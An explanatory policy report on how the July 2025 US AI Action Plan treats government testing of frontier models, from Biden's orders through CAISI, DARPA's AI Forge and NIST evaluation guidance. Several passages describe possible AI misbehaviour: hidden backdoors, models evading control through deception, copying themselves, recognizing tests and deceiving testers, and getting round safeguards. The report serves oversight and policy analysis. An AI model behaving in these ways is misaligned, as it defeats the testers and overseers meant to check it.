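# Frontier model evaluation in the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

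## What is the AI Action Plan, and how did the US government test AI models before it?

*America's AI Action Plan* is a policy document that the White House published on July 23, 2025, with the aim of winning what it calls a race for global dominance in artificial intelligence. Its first section attacks "red tape" and describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA archive copy, 2025). Near the end, however, the plan recommends that the government test the most powerful AI models to find out how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction.

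### The plan as a document

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which gave three White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The government also asked the public for ideas, partly to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, according to FEDweek's *White House Pushes Change of Direction in AI Policies*. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists the three officials named on the finished plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

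The plan has three "pillars". Pillar I covers innovation, from deregulation to research funding. Pillar II covers infrastructure, chiefly data centers, chip factories and the electric grid. Pillar III covers diplomacy and security, and includes the recommendation to test frontier models for national security risks, alongside export controls on chips. Each section gives a paragraph or two of reasoning and then a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name an agency to take the lead. Counts of these actions vary. The law firm Latham & Watkins counted more than 90 in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), while Akin, another law firm, counted over 100 in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One bullet, on building national security evaluations, appears twice word for word.

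The plan's recommendations are not formally binding, as Latham & Watkins pointed out, and neither agencies nor companies have to act on them. The plan also gives agencies no new legal powers or money. Only Congress can appropriate money, so an agency that wanted to follow a recommendation had to pay for it out of its existing budget.

On the same day Trump signed three executive orders, which, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies. They cover the purchase of "ideologically neutral" language models, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI, but none requires national security tests of frontier models. The testing recommendations therefore depended on continued White House support and on agencies finding the staff. Akin reported that Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. The American Action Forum, in *The AI Action Plan*, thought the plan's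 steps to protect innovation would be unenforceable without Congress. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing, shows that six months later Congress was still asking how lawmakers could support the plan's implementation.

### What it means to test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The plan uses the term throughout but never defines it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to the public, while the result can still affect the release.

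To test whether a model could do a hacker's work, testers can set up an isolated computer running a program with a known security flaw, hide a short password in a protected file, and ask the model to retrieve it using tools for reading and running code. If the model returns the correct password, there is little doubt that it found and exploited the flaw. The testers repeat the exercise on a few dozen programs of increasing difficulty and compare the share that the model solves with the share that human specialists solve. Biological tests are harder to score because a fully realistic one could produce a real pathogen. Testers instead ask the model questions that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need answered, or they measure how far novices get on a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help.

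A model's safeguards, the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests, also affect what such a test measures. A model that refuses the hacking exercise may still be able to complete it, and a user who gets around the refusal can use that ability. Testers therefore often measure what a model can do using a version with weaker safeguards or none, and test the safeguards separately.

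By 2023, people who consider AI risk serious but manageable were building a policy program on tests of this kind. Under this program, developers test models for dangerous capabilities and must strengthen their safeguards or pause if a result exceeds a preset threshold.

### What the government could demand

The federal government's own arrangements date from the week of October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. Two days later the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute was to develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could examine new risks. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement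 agency. NIST is not a regulator, and the institute had no power to make a company hand over a model.

The compulsory part of Biden's policy was in section 4.2 of the order, whose text appears in the Federal Register (2023). It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

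- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The order used computing power as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria, developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum,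 would take about twelve days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

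The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. In January 2024 the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the act to "compel" developers to share vital information, "especially AI safety test results".

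The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, ran a pilot survey of AI developers that month, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*. Covington & Burling, another law firm, described a mandatory survey sent to companies the bureau had identified. Under the bureau's existing rules, a company had to respond only once it received a survey. In September 2024 the bureau proposed requiring automatic quarterly reports instead, but the proposed rule did not oblige anyone to start reporting, as Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024).

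Some doubted that the act allowed this use. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that Congress had written it to boost production, build stockpiles and secure tangible goods, and that a demand for information about AI models had no real connection with any of these. Even without a lawsuit, the next president could cancel the duty, because it rested on a presidential order.

The reporting requirement in Section 4.2 was also narrower than officials sometimes made it sound. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed "to meet that bar", as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Section 4.2 required a developer with alarming results to report them, along with any measures it had taken in response. It did not require the developer to reach a passing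 score, delay the release or let the government run its own tests.

### What the companies agreed to

The government arranged access to unreleased models separately, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that the institute announced on August 29, 2024. Under a memorandum of understanding with each company, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring capabilities and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

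These memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier developers. Google and Meta, for example, were not parties to them.

Government testing of AI models, before or after release, was voluntary for developers from the start, including during the Biden years. Before 2025, a large developer did have a legal duty to tell the government the results of its own dangerous-capability tests, at least if it received the survey.

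### Repeal and renaming

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked a batch of Biden's orders, according to the official report to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Some summaries instead credit the repeal to a later order, 14179, which commissioned the action plan. In that order, Trump told advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of AI dominance.

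The repeal ended the instruction to collect test results from developers. The Defense Production Act and the bureau's general authority to survey industry remained in force, but no presidential order directed anyone to use them on frontier models. The repeal did not cancel the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were not based on section 4.2.

The institute's future was unclear for some months, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce renamed it again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI). The Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), is hostile in tone to what came before. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators,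 then promised in the next sentence that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School called the language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the next day. Carvao (2025) read the change as shifting emphasis from safety to secure innovation while keeping the commitment to standards.

Rhetoric aside, CAISI's list of tasks supports that reading. CAISI stayed inside NIST, where it would continue making voluntary agreements with developers and would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would remain central to its work.

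Three things did change. First, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but it omits two dangers from Biden's order: models that escape human control by deception, and models that copy themselves. Lutnick's statement mentions covert behavior only as something to look for in foreign adversaries' AI systems. Second, CAISI was to assess those systems and the state of international competition in AI, a job closer to intelligence analysis than to product testing. Third, CAISI was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, whereas the institute had set out in 2023 to align its work with that of similar institutes in allied countries.

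Seven weeks later the White House published the action plan. Several of its lines about CAISI, including those on backdoors and "malign foreign influence", repeat the Department of Commerce statement almost word for word.

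## What does the plan say about testing frontier models for national security risks?

The plan's main recommendations on testing are in the second-to-last section of Pillar III. That section has three sentences of reasoning and four recommended actions. Its title, in AGORA's copy, calls for the US government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models".

### The argument for testing

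The plan says the strongest models may soon create "novel national security risks", for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It also says that because America currently leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" before long. According to the plan, the government therefore needs to understand the risks as they emerge.

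The claim that models may pose new risks was a cautious prediction in July 2025, and it has since proved correct for cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had hacking abilities it judged too dangerous for public release (Rosen and Covino, *After Mythos*). The evidence for weapons is less direct. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tests, but building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

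Most measurements support the claim that America leads, though the size of the lead varies. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, performed about as well as a leading American model released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag looked closer to two months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, estimated that the performance gap had shrunk to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lead might instead grow, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another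 model's output.

American models can serve as a preview only if they are ahead and adversaries reach the same abilities fairly soon, as they have in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with two Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In mid-2026 the Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

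Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, shows how a cyberattack ability can spread from closed models to open-weight ones. In July 2026, UK and US government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest closed models had succeeded in six or seven of ten. The network was an easy target, with no active defenders and a deliberately built route through it. But only closed models had completed the attack in the testers' earlier runs, and Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

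It is less clear how long the preview would last in biology. UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and CAISI's scores suggest that the gap varies by subject. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On a test of expert-level science, they scored 74% and 79%. Neither test measures skill at making weapons, but the warning time for a biological threat may be shorter than eight months.

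Foreign developers may also choose not to reproduce a dangerous ability. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its next open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). American officials can learn little from that announcement about what the Chinese state might have in private.

The preview gives people time to prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Tests of American models would give less warning if America's lead shrank, and none if it disappeared. In that last case, the government would learn more about foreign threats by testing Chinese models directly.

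Open weights can remove the warning time even while America is ahead. If an American developer publishes the weights of its best model, foreign governments and criminals can get it the same day. They can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Only a test before release would give any warning. Yet Pillar I encourages open-weight models, partly for their "geostrategic value", and leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan does not connect this policy with its testing section, which does not specify that tests should come before release.

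In the preview argument, an American model is mainly evidence of what foreign adversaries will be able to do. Even if sound, the argument supports building better defenses but gives no reason to make the American developer change or withhold the product. A model that could help a terrorist, however, might do so through the developer's own service, well before any adversary had built an equivalent. The section's opening sentence is broad enough to include that danger, but the reasoning after it covers only foreign adversaries.

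### The four recommended actions

The plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks. Their help matters because much of what governments know about weapons is secret, so a company may be unable to judge whether its model's answer about a nuclear device is correct. Because the evaluations are a partnership, developers have to agree to them. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

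The plan also recommends that CAISI and national security agencies test adversaries' AI systems for risks that could arise when Americans use them, especially in critical infrastructure such as power grids. One risk is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. For example, a coding model might write secure software for most customers but insert flaws when a prompt names a certain company. Another risk is "malign foreign influence", which the plan does not define but which presumably covers answers slanted to suit a foreign government.

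These evaluations should also compare American and foreign capabilities and track how widely Americans adopt foreign systems. This lets the government check the plan's assumption that America leads. When a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, the government can test the model without a partnership. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud computers. In this respect, the government has easier access to a Chinese open-weight model than to an unreleased American one.

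To staff this testing, the plan recommends that federal agencies, including NIST and CAISI, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the intelligence agencies, "prioritize" recruiting leading AI researchers, but it sets no hiring target. When the plan came out, Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI had struggled as NIST lost AI and cybersecurity researchers. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the lawyer Bullock (2025) praised the testing section and wrote that the government needed the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against these risks. Recruitment could supply the personnel and expertise, but the section adds no authorities.

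The remaining recommendation is to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" AI evaluations related to national security. Evaluations need updating because they go out of date quickly. When CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models three sets of competition mathematics problems, every model scored at least 90% on every set, so the results were barely useful for comparing them. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, so CAISI keeps some tests private.

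### The stricter rule for DNA

The plan prints this recommendation twice, the second time at the end of its biosecurity section. The repetition may be accidental, but it puts AI testing next to a much stricter measure against the same danger.

That measure concerns nucleic acid synthesis, the manufacture of DNA and RNA to order. Someone building a virus from its published genetic sequence would need to buy the material or make it on a synthesis machine. Suppliers can guard against this by comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The plan recommends that the government require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers and machines that have such checks. It calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends that the White House science office help suppliers share data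 about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

For AI developers, by contrast, the plan relies on voluntary cooperation. The government can attach conditions to the scientific research it funds, which may explain the difference, but it also has leverage over AI companies as a customer. The plan uses that leverage for another purpose, recommending that the government contract only with developers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It could also have made contracts depend on security tests, but did not.

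The DNA rule would not bind private buyers without federal funding, so they could look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

### What the text leaves out

The testing section is less specific than some earlier policy. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum, White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also kept testing voluntary but gave the institute that became CAISI a concrete assignment. Set beside it and Biden's 2023 order, the plan lacks:

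- **A right of access.** No developer has to hand over a model, before or after release. The 2024 memorandum did not create such a right either, but it did specify testing before deployment.
- **A definition of covered models.** The 2024 memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted public benchmarks, according to ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum*. The plan has no equivalent.
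- **A capability threshold.** The plan sets no level of dangerous ability at which a developer or agency must act.
- **A deadline.** The 2024 memorandum gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted. The plan recommends at least two meetings a year on how to build evaluations, but no schedule for carrying them out.
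- **A consequence of a bad result.** A developer whose model fails a test does not have to fix it, delay it or withdraw it.
- **A duty to publish.** CAISI can keep its findings private. The plan recommends publishing evaluations only for Chinese models, "as appropriate", on whether they censor answers or repeat Communist Party talking points.

Some of these omissions are defensible in a short policy document. A fixed definition could soon be out of date, and without one CAISI can test any model that looks dangerous. CAISI could set its own schedule, choose its own thresholds for concern and decide to publish. But only the president or Congress could give it a right of access or the power to hold up a release.

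Bullock expected the plan's value to depend on later executive orders and agencies' work. Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted that the three orders Trump signed with the plan all promoted AI development, and asked whether the security recommendations would get orders too. A security order, Executive Order 14409, followed in June 2026. It created a category of covered models based on hacking ability but left participation voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined.

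### Does it cover loss of control?

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could act against its developers' intentions and resist correction. The testing section lists cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities", but not this risk. It mentions malicious behavior by an AI system only in the recommendation on adversaries' models. Biden's 2023 order had named the risk, and the tests in the 2024 memorandum were to cover "system autonomy" as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Lawfare.

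The plan does not rule out tests for loss of control. The words "in areas such as" leave its list of risks open, so CAISI could examine whether an American model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, read the provisions as covering models that behave unpredictably. The provisions could be used that way, but this reading goes further than their wording. CAISI could carry out all four recommendations without testing for loss of control.

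In Pillar I, the plan recommends research on "AI control systems" so that the military can rely on AI. This recommendation does not commit anyone to checking a particular model before release.

The preview argument may help explain the omission. A model that escaped its developer's control would be dangerous wherever it ran, starting inside the American company that built it, whether or not an adversary later acquired something similar. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS objected that the plan's focus on beating China downplays a possible "shared competitor," powerful AI outside any human's control. They suggested that the two countries might need to agree on guardrails, such as keeping models' written reasoning in human language so people can read it. Their colleague Oscar Delaney noted that the plan includes relatively little on transparency from American developers, whose unreleased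 models may be ahead of anything adversaries have.

### An invented example

Suppose an American company called Halden trains a new model, and its own biologists find that the model gives real help with a pathogen. Novices who use it get much further on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous lab work than novices who have only a search engine. Halden has not announced the model and plans to release it in six weeks.

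If Halden cooperates, it contacts CAISI and provides a version of the model without safeguards. CAISI brings in government specialists on biological weapons, who confirm the finding and may recognize dangerous details that Halden's staff missed. CAISI then tests the version with safeguards and finds a way around them. In line with the plan's reasoning, the government learns about the risk before the public can use the model, and health and security agencies can start to prepare for similar models abroad.

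Halden then decides how to respond. It might strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or remove some biological knowledge from the model. It might also release the model on schedule, even with open weights, which would still be consistent with the plan. CAISI can advise against that but cannot stop it. Neither CAISI nor Halden has to tell the public what CAISI found.

If Halden declines, the plan gives CAISI no way to compel it. The government may not even know the model exists. Under Biden's 2023 order, Halden would have had to report the result if it had received the Commerce Department's survey. Once Halden's model is on sale, CAISI can test it as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards switched on, and may underestimate what the model can do without them. If Halden publishes the weights, CAISI can study the model in full, but by then anyone else can too.

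In both cases the DNA rule offers some protection later on, because suppliers should screen orders for genetic material placed through a federally funded laboratory. They may not screen orders from users with no link to federal funding.

Executive Order 14409 might not change the outcome, because its definition of covered models depends on hacking ability and Halden's model is dangerous in biology. IAPS recommended in 2026 that the government also consider other dangerous abilities when deciding which models to cover. The think tank CNAS (2025) had proposed a fallback for companies like Halden, in which the White House science office and CAISI would prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

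## What does it promise for research on interpretability and evaluation, and what was delivered?

Government tests like the one in the Halden example measure what a model does under particular conditions. They do not explain why it behaves that way, and a badly designed test may be a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere. Two parts of Pillar I recommend research on these problems, one on interpretability, control and robustness, and the other on what the plan calls an "evaluations ecosystem".

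### The military case for understanding models

The first part opens with an admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers know in general how a language model works, but often cannot explain why it produced a specific output. The plan recommends "fundamental breakthroughs" in three fields:

- **Interpretability** is research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its inner workings.
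- **AI control** is research on keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set, and on letting them correct or stop it.
- **Adversarial robustness** is a system's ability to keep working properly while someone deliberately tries to trick or corrupt it.

According to the plan, people cannot predict a system they cannot explain, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defense or other areas where lives are at stake. Suppose an army uses a model to find missile launchers in aerial photographs. If most launchers in its training pictures stood in deserts, the model may have learned to look for sand. An officer who cannot find out what it learned has no way of knowing whether it will work over a forest. With better research, the plan says, the country could use AI "to [its] fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

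A safety justification starts from the same ignorance but leads to a different policy. If nobody can explain a powerful model, it might have dangerous tendencies that its developer has missed, which is a reason to hold it back until someone can check. On this view, ignorance leads companies and governments to use AI too soon, whereas in the military argument it leads the armed forces to use AI too little. The military argument is also mainly about systems that fail their operators, and it applies less to a model that works well for its operators but endangers everyone else.

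The two arguments still support much of the same research. A method that could show whether a model relies on sand might also show whether it is deceiving its testers. Bullock, the lawyer who praised the plan's testing section, thought each of the three actions recommended here would probably also help make frontier AI more secure.

The first action is a technology program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The second is to give the three fields priority in a forthcoming national plan for AI research. The third is a "hackathon initiative", in which several agencies would recruit talented people from universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

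### AI Forge, the DARPA program

DARPA has set up the recommended program under the name AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. On June 1 it published a research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), which quotes the plan's recommendation as its origin and lists fifteen research challenges, five in each field.

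The agenda keeps the plan's military justification. DARPA argues that national security, where lives are at stake, needs AI that can act faster than traditional human oversight allows, and that companies underfund the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Some frontier companies do have their own interpretability teams, so interpretability is probably less underfunded than problems such as keeping an AI agent from leaking data between classified networks. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) The program's launch statement, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), hypothesizes that such research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies".

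The agenda's technical detail, however, goes well beyond the plan and covers much of what worries safety researchers. One interpretability challenge is to move from correlation to cause. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered to the output. A causal method would identify the internal mechanism responsible, so that a researcher could alter it and check whether the output changes as predicted. Another challenge is to automate explanations, since experts cannot examine every large model by hand. DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent explanations that do not match what the model did, which would lead people to trust it too much.

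The control challenges cover two ways a model can end up with the wrong aim: goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people wanted, and goal misgeneralization, where a model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognize when they are uncertain and stop to ask for guidance. It also wants secure enclosures for agents, designed on the assumption that an agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from its operator's. The research program created under the plan treats loss of control as a technical problem to solve, although the plan's testing section does not mention it.

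The agenda also includes DARPA's finding that results from today's fixed tests "do not credibly predict real-world performance", partly because a capable agent may recognize that it is being tested. DARPA asks for tests that change over time, disrupt the agent's surroundings, probe for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. If DARPA is right, CAISI's evaluations need this research too.

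The program's military purpose shapes some choices. One robustness challenge concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after deployment. An adversary could feed such a model corrupted data, and the results of tests run before deployment may no longer apply to it. DARPA nevertheless "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. If the program had been justified by safety, DARPA might first have asked whether to deploy such systems at all.

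People in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the program's work "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

### How much money, and how far it has got

DARPA's request for information from universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year, with "several" awards annually. The first funding cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the contractor that runs the program's online forum. The cap excludes computing, which is provided through cloud services.

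AI Forge's public documents give no total budget, but ten projects at the maximum award would cost $15 million before computing, which gives a rough sense of scale. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that NSF is putting $380 million into a network of automated laboratories, which carries out a different Pillar I recommendation. Laboratories cost more than researchers' salaries, so the two sums are not a direct measure of priorities. Still, AI Forge looks modest for a program seeking "fundamental breakthroughs".

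Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on a single challenge. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects the proposals, and a governing council chooses which teams present their ideas and which receive money. Winners have twelve months to do the work and then demonstrate the results. They should normally release what they produce under a permissive open-source license, so companies and other researchers can use it.

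In late August 2026 the forum had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By late November its home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed nine challenges for a second cycle and had added a fourth field, "AI assurance", which includes the problem of justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. One new challenge in the control field concerns AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own.

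The home page listed no awards, but this is weak evidence that DARPA had not chosen its first projects, because the page was out of date and still promised that a schedule would appear on October 23. Any project that started after late August will run until at least late summer 2027, more than two years after the plan. The program has begun but has not published any research results yet.

### The national research plan and the hackathon

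Work on the national research plan began before the AI Action Plan appeared. In April 2025, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version, and it posted 333 responses. The new version is supposed to guide federal AI research for three to five years. In March 2026 NITRD was still describing it as a future document, and no final version could be found as of December.

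In September 2025 the White House's budget and science directors sent agencies a memo that included the three fields among research priorities for fiscal year 2027. It named the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and their robustness against attack, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The memo may matter more than the missing strategy because agencies use such guidance to draw up their budget requests, although Congress decides what they get.

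A national security technology strategy followed in August 2026. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reports that the strategy's appendix lists "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security" among twelve subfields of AI. AI is one of fifteen critical areas in the strategy, so being listed is a fairly weak form of priority. The White House has promised more detailed strategies for individual technologies.

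There is no known record that the hackathon took place. CAISI was one of the agencies meant to organize it, but the hackathon is not among the recommendations that NIST matched to its own work in March 2026. This omission is weak evidence that the event never happened, because NIST's selection also omits AI Forge, which certainly exists. The agencies may have held the hackathon under another name, merged it with something else or dropped it.

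### Evaluations as evidence for regulators

The plan's second research part treats evaluations as the AI industry's way of assessing "performance and reliability". Dangerous capabilities do not come up. It recommends five actions:

- NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law.
- NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies should support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models.
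- CAISI should host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned about building evaluations.
- The Department of Energy and NSF should invest in testbeds, secure real-world settings where researchers can try out AI systems for uses such as farming, transportation and healthcare.
- The Commerce Department should convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations, to develop measurement techniques that work at scale and across different systems.

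Before the list, the plan recommends that regulators gradually look into using evaluations when they apply existing law, which is unusual advice in a deregulatory plan. This recommendation does not call for a new law or agency. The idea is that a law often states a general standard, and an evaluation can supply evidence on whether an AI product meets it.

In medicine, for example, software meant to diagnose disease can count as a medical device, and before selling many such devices, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are safe and effective. If a company built a product on a general-purpose model to look for lung cancer in chest scans, the FDA could test it on a private collection of scans from many hospitals, with confirmed diagnoses, and count how many cancers it missed and how many healthy patients it flagged. The FDA could set a minimum score and repeat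 the test whenever the company replaced the underlying model. Every company would then take the same test of whether it met the existing legal standard.

Such a test could make regulation stricter or looser. It might expose a product that had looked good only on its maker's own data. It might also let a company replace a slow clinical study with a quick score, which would be a mistake if the score predicted patients' outcomes poorly. The plan leans toward faster adoption. Elsewhere in Pillar I, it recommends "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could "rapidly deploy and test AI tools" if they share their data and results. The FDA, the Securities and Exchange Commission and other regulators would allow this, with support from NIST's evaluation work. Bullock thought this would also help oversight, because regulators would gain experience with AI.

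Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compared the proposed ecosystem to FDA approvals. The comparison suits the lung cancer product, which already needs approval by law, but not frontier models in general, which no agency has to approve before release. If an evaluation found that a frontier model was helpful to bioterrorists, there would be no existing approval process that could use the finding. The sentence about regulators could therefore lead to binding tests in medicine, banking or aviation, but it does little to fill the gap in the plan's national security section.

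The plan does not name a regulator to go first or set a date. The closest visible follow-up is a series of online roundtables that NIST and the White House science office organized in spring 2026 on obstacles to AI adoption in healthcare, finance and education. The roundtables' stated goal was a roadmap of CAISI evaluation projects "to lower barriers".

### Guidance on how to evaluate

In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave its outside advisory committee a presentation that matched its work to the plan's recommendations. For the guidelines it listed three documents:

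- **NIST AI 800-2** covers automated evaluations, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. It is about making results valid, transparent and reproducible. It was still a draft, with public comments due by March 31.
- **NIST AI 800-3** covers statistical models for evaluations.
- **NIST AI 800-4** covers monitoring AI systems after deployment.

Evaluators need statistics to judge whether a difference between two models' scores is meaningful. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about twice the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or eight percentage points. Its true success rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A second model that answers 84 correctly may be no better, so an agency could not reliably choose between them on those scores.

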